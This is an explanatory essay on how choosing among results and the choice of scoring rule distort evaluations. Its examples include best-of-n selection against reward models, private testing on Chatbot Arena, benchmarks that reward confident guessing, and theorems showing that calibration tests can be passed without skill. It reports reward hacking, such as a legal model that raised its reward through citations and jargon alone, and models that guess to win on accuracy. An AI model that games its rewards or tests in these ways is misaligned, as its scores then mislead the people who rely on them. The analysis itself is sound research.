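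Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Whether or Where?*. They paired each of 13 reward models with five kinds of task that have checkable answers, and selected from up to 32 answers per question. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers showed no sign of being worse than average. The six exceptions all involved writing computer code. With one reward model, accuracy on code was highest when picking the higher-scoring of two answers, and about 6 percentage points lower when picking the top-scoring of 32. With three others, picking an answer at random was more accurate than any selection by score, and 8 to 17 points more accurate than picking the top-scoring of 32.

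One of those three was a Starling model with 7 billion parameters. Kwa and colleagues had tested a Starling model of the same size and thought it was probably light-tailed. A light tail is therefore weak reassurance when errors depend on quality. Gui and colleagues proved that even normally distributed errors can make selection worse than random choice if the worst answers have the most variable scores. They also found that the spread of the top scores did not help predict which combinations would fail. Checking whether the top-scoring answers were correct did help, although a reward model's ordinary accuracy at ranking answers predicted the failures about as well.

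Such a check can find the point where selection starts to do harm, which Maier and colleagues say nobody can know in advance. But it needs tasks with checkable answers, and a test on 32 answers cannot show what would happen with 32,000.

More data about people's preferences helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The largest true gain that selection could achieve grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it followed that formula exactly, 500 times as much data would make the gain only about 40% larger. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the evidence that the growth is slow is stronger than the evidence for its exact form. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that combining several reward models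 also reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports diminishing gains from repeatedly retraining reward models on new human judgements.

None of this helps if the score never measured quality. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal-reasoning system on a reward for surface features such as citations and legal jargon. The reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while a separate measure of true performance stayed close to zero.

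### The best of 27 equal systems

Suppose a company has 27 versions of an AI system, each of which would answer 60% of all possible questions correctly. It tests them on 500 questions and publishes only the best result. Each score has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/500), or 2.2 percentage points, and the highest of 27 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. The company can therefore expect to publish a score of about 64.4%.

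With 50,000 questions the standard error is ten times smaller, and the best version scores about 60.4%.

| Versions tested | Best score, 500 questions | Best score, 50,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 5 | 62.5% | 60.3% |
| 27 | 64.4% | 60.4% |
| 100 | 65.5% | 60.5% |
| 1,000 | 67.1% | 60.7% |

Unlike the editor's top applicant, the winner here is no better than the others. All of the variation is luck, so r² is zero and the formula gives the winner an expected accuracy of 60%. Readers can make that correction only if the company tells them about the other 26 versions. Otherwise, they will compare 64.4% with a rival's unselected 62% and choose the worse system. A second test on new questions would expose the mistake, because the winner's expected score there is 60%.

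### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The number 27 comes from a real dispute over Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous AI systems, and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each system, and developers advertise high rankings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined data on about 2 million of these contests and found that some developers tested many versions privately and published only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Google had 10 private versions between January and March, and academic laboratories had none.

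To see how much this could help, Singh and colleagues submitted the same system twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other systems between them. They also submitted two versions of a larger system, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine others in between. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company that competes on the site.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but a developer who picks the best of many scores exploits that noise. The intervals were roughly 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 points. A developer who submitted 27 identical copies could therefore expect the best to score about 20 points too high.

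LMArena estimated the advantage at around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, probably because it assumed more votes for each system. It was also right to reject a simulation by Singh and colleagues in which private testing raised scores by far more. They had chosen the spread of the simulated scores themselves, and they reported the result inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

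The organisers' best argument is that the advantage shrinks as visitors cast new votes on the released system, much as the forecaster's score drops in her second year. They also argued that a good benchmark should help developers find their best version. Both points are reasonable if the versions really differ in quality and the public gets the one that was tested. With Llama 4, the public got a different version. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the organisers said that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was customised to appeal to human voters. New votes on that entry would have measured its appeal more precisely, but would have given no information about the version that people could download.

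Arena has kept private testing but changed how it reports the results. Under its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, developers may test several unreleased versions and see the scores privately. If they release one, its score counts as preliminary until enough new votes come in. This corrects most of the inflation from luck, but readers still can't see how many versions a developer tried.

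### Choosing the analysis

Scientists can do the same thing with a single set of data by analysing it in several ways and reporting the one that worked. Many fields call a result statistically significant if one at least as striking would turn up less than 5% of the time when there was no real effect. The 5% figure applies only if the researcher had a single analysis in mind. With five independent analyses, the chance that at least one reaches significance by luck is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%.

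Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn measured this in *False-Positive Psychology* (2011). They generated thousands of random datasets with no real effect and allowed themselves a few choices that psychologists often made. Choosing among two related outcome measures and their average raised the rate of false positives from 5% to 9.5%. Adding ten more people to each group when the first result was not significant raised it to 7.7%. Allowing both of these choices, along with the options of controlling for gender and dropping one of three experimental conditions, raised it to 61%.

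The researchers then took the same liberties in an experiment with real people. Students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, then gave their date of birth. According to the published analysis, the Beatles song made students almost a year and a half younger, a statistically significant result. The researchers had adjusted for the ages of the students' fathers, left out a third song, and checked the results after every ten or so participants to decide whether to stop.

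This practice is now called p-hacking, after the p-value used to judge significance. Researchers can do it without being dishonest. A researcher who expects an effect may sincerely think that the analysis that found it was the most sensible one, even though they would have thought the same of a different analysis if that one had found it. Readers who see only one analysis cannot tell how many others the researcher would have accepted. This is the main argument for preregistration, which means publishing the analysis plan before collecting the data.

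### Choosing the patients

Surgeons can improve their results by choosing which patients to operate on. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards that showed how many heart bypass patients had died under each hospital and surgeon. The states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons who took difficult cases would not look bad. But a surgeon examining a patient can see signs of risk that the adjustment leaves out.

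Suppose the official formula gives each of a surgeon's 100 patients a 4% risk of dying. The surgeon can tell that 20 of them are frail and have a 12% risk, while the other 80 have a 2% risk. If she operates on everyone, about four patients will die, as the formula predicts. If she turns the frail patients away, her death rate falls to 2%, half the predicted rate, so she appears to be better than expected.

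David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues looked for this effect in *Is More Information Better?* (2003). They used 1987 to 1994 records from Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, to compare changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes elsewhere. After the report cards came in, bypass surgery in the two states shifted towards healthier patients. The report cards did seem to help match sicker patients with suitable hospitals, but costs rose overall and health outcomes got worse, especially among sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

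The study was better suited to the question than the report cards were because it followed heart attack patients whether or not they had surgery. It therefore included patients whom every surgeon refused. A death rate among surgical patients leaves them out, so it can fall even while more people with heart disease are dying. The study covers only two states and the first few years, so it does not show that every report card has this effect.

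### Reusing the ImageNet test

Choosing among results does not always do much damage. Throughout the 2010s, researchers compared image-recognition systems using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They repeatedly tested new systems on the same 50,000 photographs, kept the ideas that scored well and dropped the rest. Many people feared that the apparent progress came partly from adapting to the quirks of those photographs.

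In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues checked whether researchers had been fitting their systems to the test photographs. They collected new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and tested existing systems on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the systems finished in almost the same order as before. If reusing the old photographs had caused the drop, the newest systems should have lost the most, since they came after the most years of reuse, but they tended to lose less than the older ones. Recht and colleagues thought the most likely explanation for the drop was that the new photographs were slightly harder.

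The size of the test helps explain why. With 50,000 questions, as in the table above, choosing the best of 1,000 equally good systems raises the score by less than one point, while real progress on ImageNet over those years added many points. In theory, researchers can inflate scores much faster by adjusting each new system in response to earlier scores, but there is little sign that they did so here.

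In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt concludes more generally that rankings of systems often carry over to new data even when the scores do not. This helps people who only want to know which system is better, but is less useful for deciding whether a system is accurate enough to read medical scans. Rankings can also be misleading if test answers leak into the training data, because the leak can help some systems much more than others.

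### Predicting a result and fitting it afterwards

People generally give more credit to a theory that predicted a result than to one devised afterwards to explain it. It isn't obvious why they should, since the theory and the evidence may be the same in both cases. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober defend a moderate version of this preference in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004).

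Their explanation is that anybody who builds a theory from data can overfit, which means fitting the theory to accidents of the data as well as to the real pattern. Suppose two weather forecasters each have a rule that gives the right answer for 18 of the last 20 days. One wrote her rule before those days began. The other wrote his afterwards, with separate clauses for Tuesdays and for days after a full moon. With enough clauses he could have matched any 20 days of weather, so the match is little evidence that his rule will work tomorrow. Her score is better evidence because her rule could easily have failed.

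Hitchcock and Sober think the timing matters only as a clue to whether somebody has overfitted. If readers can see that the second forecaster kept his rule simple, accepting a worse fit rather than adding another clause, they may have no reason to prefer hers. Statisticians can weigh fit against simplicity formally, for instance with the Akaike information criterion, which penalises a model for each adjustable quantity. A theory fitted afterwards can therefore be respectable, but readers need to know how its author arrived at it, and they usually see only the finished theory.

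Correct predictions can also mislead people who never see the wrong ones. Suppose a tipster writes to 1,024 people, telling half of them that a share will rise this week and the other half that it will fall. Each week after that, he writes only to those who received the right answer, and splits them the same way. After ten weeks, one person has received ten correct predictions in a row, each made in advance. She has no reason to trust the eleventh, but she can't know that without seeing the letters he sent to everyone else.

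## Fitting the answers to the scoring rule

The newspaper's forecaster could raise her score by calling in sick because the paper counted only the days she forecast. If the editor counted every day and treated a missing forecast as wrong, she would do better to forecast every evening, even when she had no idea. Either way, she can raise her score without learning anything about the weather. A better scoring rule can remove this incentive, but that benefit is lost if the editor pays only the forecaster with the highest score.

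### One point or nothing

Most tests of AI systems give one point for a right answer and nothing for an error or for "I don't know". If a system's best answer has probability *q* of being right, answering earns *q* points on average and abstaining earns none, so answering scores better whenever *q* is above zero. A system that names a random date when asked for a stranger's birthday gains 1/365 of a point on average, but gives a false answer 364 times out of 365.

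The usual remedy is to deduct points for errors. If each error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, the expected score from answering is

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*q* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *q* is greater than *t*, so answering raises the expected score only when the system's confidence is above *t*. For *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. A system that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. One that is 70% sure can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points and should say that it doesn't know. Examiners can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving three quarters of a point for "I don't know" and nothing for an error.

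Exams for people have used such penalties for decades, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT.

### Hallucinations as exam technique

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this arithmetic to explain why language models, the systems behind chatbots, still state plausible falsehoods. In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text, and it will make errors about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. In later training, developers could teach the model to admit ignorance. But they compare models on benchmarks where admitting ignorance scores no better than an error, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits ignorance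 when it is unsure.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses an AI grader with a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for a response that doesn't help the user, which could include "I don't know", and 5 or 6 for a fair response with some factual errors.

OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's systems on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on the other 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. On accuracy alone, o4-mini looks slightly better, although it made almost three times as many errors.

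A successor paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), reports a similar comparison and adds a second run in which the instructions said always to make a best guess:

| System | Instructions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
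| o4-mini | Told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

GPT-5-mini went from clearly behind to slightly ahead, though it had no additional knowledge in the second run. If its other answers stayed the same, only about 9% of its extra guesses were right. Those guesses still raised its accuracy by nearly 6 points, while its errors more than tripled.

The same researchers tried a simple way of reducing errors on four leading systems. They asked each question twice, had the system judge whether its two answers agreed, and counted it as abstaining if they did not. Accuracy fell for all four systems, including from 49% to 36% for Grok 4, so a developer who went by accuracy would have rejected the change. When each error lost a point, all four scored higher, and Grok 4's average score rose from 0.02 to 0.21.

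They propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a system can adjust how readily it answers. When they did this, their error-reducing method raised scores at every penalty, even zero. At zero, though, they had the system choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so that result is less impressive than it sounds. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four systems scored below zero without the method, so they would have done better by never answering, even though they had been told the penalty.

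This is good evidence that guessing improves accuracy, and that accuracy hides a difference that matters to users. It is weaker evidence that benchmarks are the main reason systems guess. OpenAI released a system that abstained on half the questions, so developers can resist the incentive. There are also other incentives to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the people who rate answers for reward models often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and a benchmark with a better scoring rule would not change that preference.

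### Benchmarks that penalise errors

Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, introduced a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above 50%.

When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led with a score of 4.8 and answered 36% of questions correctly. GPT-5 answered 39% correctly, but it gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest, or about 49% of all questions, and scored about −10. Only three of the 36 systems scored above zero, so a system that refused every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues call this result a limitation. It seems fair if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, since most of these systems were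 wrong more often than right. In practice, every system attempted at least 42% of the questions.

The penalty didn't stop a model that guessed often from winning. Gemini 3 Pro soon took first place, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, even though it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer on 88% of the questions it didn't get right. It answered enough questions correctly to offset the penalty for its wrong answers.

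Systems have since improved a great deal. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version from October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but comes third with 46. These figures imply that Fable was wrong on about 22% of questions, while Gemini was right on about 59% and wrong on 5%. Without a penalty for errors, Fable would lead Gemini by 9 points. With a penalty of 3 points per error, the same answers would give Gemini about 45 and Fable about 2. The right choice depends on how much an error would harm the user, and either system might answer differently if told that the penalty was 3.

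Developers can also build the penalty into training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without badly hurting performance, especially in larger systems. It is harder to train one system to follow whatever threshold a user sets. Wu and colleagues tried this earlier, but their system behaved much the same at every threshold.

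*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces that failure to the way the training method scales rewards. For several answers to the same question, the method subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If the answers earn only two rewards, one for right and one for wrong, the division cancels out the size of the penalty, so a 9-point error affects training no more than a 1-point error. Their fix removes the division and scales down the rewards at high thresholds, which keeps the relative value of answering and abstaining the same but stops the largest penalties from dominating.

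As the accuracy threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the system went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. That is progress, but a user who asked for 90% accuracy would have got 81%. Better incentives can't fully solve this, because they don't lead a system to abstain when it is highly confident in a wrong answer. *CalibraRL* (2026) found that a substantial share of wrong answers came with high confidence.

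### The Brier score

A forecaster who can state a probability, such as "70% chance of rain", doesn't have to choose between answering and abstaining, and the editor can score the number. A scoring rule is *proper* if she gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. It is *strictly proper* if every other report gives her a worse expected score.

Some natural rules are improper. Suppose the editor starts from a score of 1 and deducts the distance between the forecast and what happened, counting rain as 1 and a dry day as 0. A forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of rain expects to score 0.58 if she says so, and 0.70 if she claims to be certain of rain. Under this rule, a forecaster who thinks one outcome is more likely than the other does best by claiming to be certain of it.

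The Brier score, which dates from 1950, deducts the square of the distance instead. In its simplest form, it gives 1 − (*y* − *x*)² for a forecast *y* and an outcome *x*. If the forecaster believes that the probability of rain is *p*, her expected deduction is

*p*(1 − *y*)² + (1 − *p*)*y*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*y* − *p*)²

The first term on the right does not depend on her report, and the second is smallest only when *y* = *p*, so reporting honestly is her single best strategy.

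For a forecaster who believes 70%, the possible scores are:

| Report | Score if it rains | Score if dry | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

The proof assumes that she wants the highest expected score and cannot influence the outcome. It holds whether or not her beliefs are accurate.

Language models spend their first stage of training under another proper rule, the logarithmic score, which depends on the probability the system gave to the word that actually came next. This rule penalizes wrong guesses, because any probability given to a wrong word is unavailable for the right one. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* overlooks this penalty in its rival account of hallucinations. It aptly compares them to a schoolchild's guesses in an exam, but attributes them to this first stage,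 on the grounds that right guesses are rewarded and wrong ones go unpunished. Kalai and colleagues note that systems often have well-calibrated probabilities after the first stage, meaning that the probabilities match how often the system is right. The problem arises later, when the system has to turn those probabilities into a single answer and is rewarded for answering by a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise.

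### When only the winner gets a prize

Few organisations pay forecasters according to their Brier scores. Most rank forecasters and reward those at the top, so a forecaster can sometimes have a better chance of a reward by reporting probabilities they don't believe, even under a proper scoring rule.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and another believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, so her chance of winning rises to 80% by her own estimate. Her expected Brier score falls only from 0.84 to about 0.82.

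Her rival has a reason to exaggerate too. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled people who care about both their score and beating another forecaster. They found that such people should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe.

The temptation can be strong when many people compete. Imagine that a hundred people forecast ten tennis matches, and all of them correctly believe that each favourite has a 70% chance of winning. If everyone reports 70%, they tie, and each has a 1% chance of winning the prize in a draw. If one of them instead reports 90% for every match, she gains 0.08 on the others whenever a favourite wins and loses 0.32 whenever one is beaten. She comes first outright if at least nine favourites win, which has about a 15% chance of happening. Most of the time she will come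 last, but second place wins no prize either. She is gambling like the bank's traders, but here the contest itself gives her a reason to.

Real contestants do think this way. Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions, runs an annual contest to predict American college basketball results. The 2017 winner, Andrew Landgraf, said he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five. Witkowski and colleagues point out that this harms organisers in two ways, because the forecasts are no longer honest and the contestants spend effort predicting each other.

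Exaggeration does not always make the combined forecast worse. Under one model of what forecasters know, a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. But organisers have better ways of combining forecasts, and those can make good use of honest reports.

### Lotteries for honest forecasters

One repair is to base every forecaster's payment on her score instead of giving a single prize to the winner. Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, proposed paying each forecaster according to the difference between her score and the average of the others'. She can't change the others' scores by changing her own report, so honesty remains optimal. Without a subsidy the payments sum to zero, so forecasters who score below average must pay. The organiser also gives up the publicity of a single large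 prize, such as the $1 million Netflix offered for better predictions of its customers' film ratings.

Witkowski and colleagues keep the single prize but award it by lottery. They first proved that no contest without chance can always make honesty strictly best. A forecaster can report infinitely many different probabilities, but each outcome has only finitely many possible winners, so some different reports must lead to exactly the same winners. A forecaster who believes one of those reports does just as well by giving another.

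In their lottery, a better Brier score raises a forecaster's chance of winning. With two forecasters, the first one's chance is half of (1 + her score − her rival's score). In the example above, if she honestly reports 80% and her rival reports 90%, her chance of the prize is 48.5% if the event happens and 58.5% if it does not. Given her 80% belief, that is 50.5% overall. Reporting 95% would reduce her overall chance to about 49.4%, so she does better by reporting honestly.

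The drawback is that the lottery is close to a coin toss, so the worse forecaster will often win. Witkowski and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, no other contest that rewards honest forecasts between two people over one event picks the more accurate forecaster more often. With many events, organizers can do better by running a separate lottery for each and giving the prize to whoever wins the most. The chance of picking the best forecaster then approaches certainty as the number of events grows. But honesty is guaranteed only if learning about one event would not change a forecaster's beliefs about the others. That assumption is reasonable for unrelated questions but not for, say, an election in fifty states, where a surprise in one state makes surprises in the others more likely.

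### Easy questions and borrowed forecasts

A proper rule gives forecasters a reason to be honest, but their scores also depend on which questions they are asked. A forecaster in a desert where it rains on 1% of days can report 1% every evening and expect a Brier score of 0.99. A forecaster on a stormy coast where the chance of rain is always 50%, and who reports 50%, will score 0.75. Both are honest, and their scores differ only because of the weather. Brier scores are therefore useful for comparing forecasters who answered the same questions, but can be badly misleading when the questions were different. AI benchmarks have the same problem. When Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy from its benchmark, most systems' scores fell, although the systems had not changed.

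A good score also doesn't show that forecasters understand what they are forecasting. If the newspaper's forecaster copies the national weather service's percentages every evening, she will get the same Brier score as the service, even if she can't read a pressure chart.

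## Passing a performance test without skill

Even without copying the national weather service, a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass some well-regarded tests. Mathematicians have proved this for a wide class of tests of probability forecasts, and economists have proved something similar about investment returns. Both results depend on the same weakness of track records, which show how a method did only in the circumstances that arose. An examiner may also need to know how it would have done in others.

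### Dawid's calibration test

A single day can't show whether a forecast of a 70% chance of rain was right, because the forecast allows for both wet and dry weather. In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid proposed checking forecasts in groups. The examiner groups together days given roughly the same probability of rain and works out what fraction of each group was wet. If it rained on about 70% of the 70% days, about 20% of the 20% days, and so on, the forecaster is *well calibrated*. Dawid proved that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will pass this test in the long run, whatever the climate.

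To get a single number, the examiner can average the gaps between forecast and frequency:

error = Σ (*n*/*T*) × |*f* − *d*|

The sum runs over the different forecasts *d* that she used. For each forecast, *n* is the number of days she used it and *f* is the share of those days with rain. *T* is the total number of days.

The test detects real mistakes. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's findings about pundits between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave rosy scenarios a 65% chance, but only 15% came true, while pessimists gave bleak ones a 70% chance and only 12% came true.

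Passing the test means much less. Suppose it rains in a town every second day, and three people forecast the weather there. In both columns of figures, lower is better:

| Forecasts | Calibration error | Average squared error, which the Brier score deducts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% every day | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0% before dry days, 100% before wet ones | 0 | 0 |
| 10% before dry days, 90% before wet ones | 0.10 | 0.01 |

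A forecaster who knows only how often it rains overall can predict that base rate every day and get a perfect calibration score, beating someone who can nearly always tell which days will be wet. Foster and Hart therefore argue in *Calibeating* that examiners should test expertise with the Brier score, which also reflects how well a forecaster separates wet days from dry ones.

Calibrated forecasts are still of some use. Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that people who act on them could not have done better in the long run by responding to any of the forecasts differently, such as by treating every "70%" as 60%. But hearing "50%" every evening doesn't help the townspeople tell wet days from dry ones, so they will either carry umbrellas on dry days or get wet.

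An expert with something to sell can exploit this. Suppose an analyst knows a share has an 80% chance of rising on half of all days and a 20% chance on the other half. Whenever she gives it at least a 50% chance, her clients buy it and pay her a commission. If she is honest, they buy on half of the days, but if she says 50% every day, they buy every day and she is still perfectly calibrated. Jain and Perchet (2026), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, prove that for a broad class of processes an informed expert can pass the test by blending the true probabilities into averages in this way. In their ten-day example, truthful forecasts of 80% and 20% matched the weather exactly, and so did vaguer forecasts of 60% and 40%.

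### Forecasting against an opponent

A forecaster who always forecasts the base rate has to know it to pass the calibration test. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster can pass without knowing it. They gave a method whose forecasts become calibrated on every possible sequence of wet and dry days, including one chosen by an opponent who knows the method and sees all past forecasts.

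The forecaster has to choose her forecasts partly at random. Otherwise the opponent could work out each forecast in advance, make it rain whenever she was going to say less than 50%, and keep it dry the rest of the time. Her calibration error would then be at least 50 percentage points. If she randomises, the opponent knows the odds of each forecast but not which one she will give.

One simple method uses only the forecaster's own record. She forecasts only in multiples of 10%, and for each one she tallies how many more wet days there have been than her forecasts implied. It can't have rained less than she said on her 0% days, or more than she said on her 100% days. So there must be two neighbouring forecasts where it has rained at least as often as she said at the lower one and no more often than she said at the upper one. She picks one of those two at random.

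Suppose it has rained on six more of the forecaster's 50% days than expected, and on three fewer of her 60% days. A wet day tomorrow would make her record worse if she says 50% and better if she says 60%, while a dry day would do the opposite. She chooses at random, saying 50% with probability 1/3 and 60% with probability 2/3. The error of six then gets half the weight of the error of three, so the expected harm and benefit nearly cancel whether or not it rains.

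Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, explains why a method like this must exist, using a proof he first gave in 1995. He treats forecasting as a game against a rainmaker, who chooses the weather, possibly at random. If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, she could work out the chance of rain each evening, round it to the nearest number she is allowed to use, and announce it. Every strategy of the rainmaker therefore has a reply that keeps her calibrated.

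The next step uses John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. In a finite game where one player's gain is the other's loss and both may randomise, neither gains by making the other commit to a strategy first. The forecaster must therefore have a single randomised strategy that keeps her calibrated against every rainmaker. Without the theorem, this would not follow from her having a suitable strategy for each rainmaker, just as, in Hart's example, every child having a mother does not mean that one woman is the mother of every child.

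Foster and Vohra had written up their result by 1991, but according to Hart, many journals rejected it without review on the grounds that it "cannot be true".

Hart's proof also shows that the forecaster needs at most *N*³ days to guarantee an expected error of at most 1/*N*. That limit is 1,000 days for an error of 10 percentage points, about 22 years for 5 points and about 2,700 years for 1 point. An examiner can't expose the unskilled forecaster by demanding a small error sooner, because an honest expert who uses many different probabilities needs about as long to show that she is calibrated. More recent methods are slightly faster. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm for an improvement that earlier researchers had proved possible without providing a workable method.

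### Stricter tests

An examiner could also check the frequencies within subsets of days. Suppose the weather repeats a cycle of two dry days followed by two wet ones. A forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated over all days, over odd-numbered days and over even-numbered days. She fails if the examiner looks only at days that follow two dry ones, because it always rains then.

Adding more checks like this does not solve the problem. In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing can eventually pass every check on any list numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even one that includes every check a computer program could carry out.

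Sandroni then showed that the problem extends beyond calibration. Suppose a test reaches a verdict after a fixed number of days, using only the forecasts and the weather, and anyone who knows the true probabilities has at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are. Sandroni proved that someone who knows nothing can also have at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever the weather does.

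The argument again uses a game against a rainmaker. Even if the rainmaker chooses at random, the rainmaker's strategy sets a chance of rain for each day, given the days before it. A forecaster who knew the strategy could announce those chances, and she would probably pass the test because her forecasts would be true. So for each strategy, some way of forecasting would probably pass, and a version of the minimax theorem again implies that a single way of forecasting works against every strategy.

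Keeping the test secret does not help much, because a forecaster who faces an unknown choice among good tests can treat the mixture as one good test, as Foster and Vohra point out. Dropping the deadline does not help either. Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, extended the result to almost every test of day-by-day forecasts and outcomes, including tests that need an infinite record. The exceptions depend on the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that guarantees certain sets exist without giving a way to construct them, so they are unlikely to be useful to an examiner.

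These theorems apply only to tests that must accept an expert whatever the truth turns out to be. If the examiner can rule out some climates in advance, she can use a test that an ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing. Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra also found a test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only with a great deal of computation. Even a forecaster who passes without skill may have a much worse Brier score than a real expert who forecasts the same days.

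### Testing the whole theory

In all these tests, the examiner sees only the forecasts for the weather that occurred. The examiner could instead ask the forecaster, before the first day, for a complete theory that gives the chance of rain after every possible history. Two theories might give identical forecasts for the weather that occurred but disagree about what would have followed if the first week had been wet. In *A Nonmanipulable Test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) constructed a test that uses this extra information.

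Their examiner starts with a list of weather sequences chosen so that, for any possible sequence and any number of days, some sequence on the list matches it for that many days from the start. Around each listed sequence, the examiner marks a region containing all the sequences that begin the same way, and makes the regions so small that the theory gives almost no chance of the weather landing in any of them. The examiner then repeats this with smaller and smaller regions, and rejects the theory if the weather keeps landing in them without exactly matching a listed sequence. To set the size of the regions, the examiner needs the theory's probabilities for weather that may never occur, so forecasts for the actual days aren't enough.

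A true theory passes the test with probability one. No matter how an ignorant forecaster randomises among theories, there are weather sequences on which she is certain to fail.

That protection is weaker than it sounds, because the weather on which she fails is plentiful in a topological sense but may be very unlikely. Given any finite list of possible climates, she can choose a theory that will probably pass under all of them. Olszewski and Sandroni do not claim that she will usually fail the test. The original test also needs an infinite record. They describe a version that rejects theories after a finite time, with a small risk of rejecting a true one, but there is no general limit on how long the examiner may have to wait.

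The test might still deter ignorant people from applying. Suppose the examiner pays £1,000 for a theory and charges £10,000 if it fails, and a true theory has a 1% chance of failing. Someone who knows the truth expects to gain £900. An ignorant person who judges the offer by its worst case sees an almost certain loss of £9,000 and refuses, but a more optimistic one may accept.

### Contracts for experts who can learn

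Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, study more general contracts, in which payment depends on what the applicant reports and what then happens. They first restate an older impossibility result. If experts can't learn anything further, every charlatan would accept any contract that every expert would accept. This is because a charlatan's opinion about the outcome might also be an expert's, and two people with the same opinion would judge the contract the same way.

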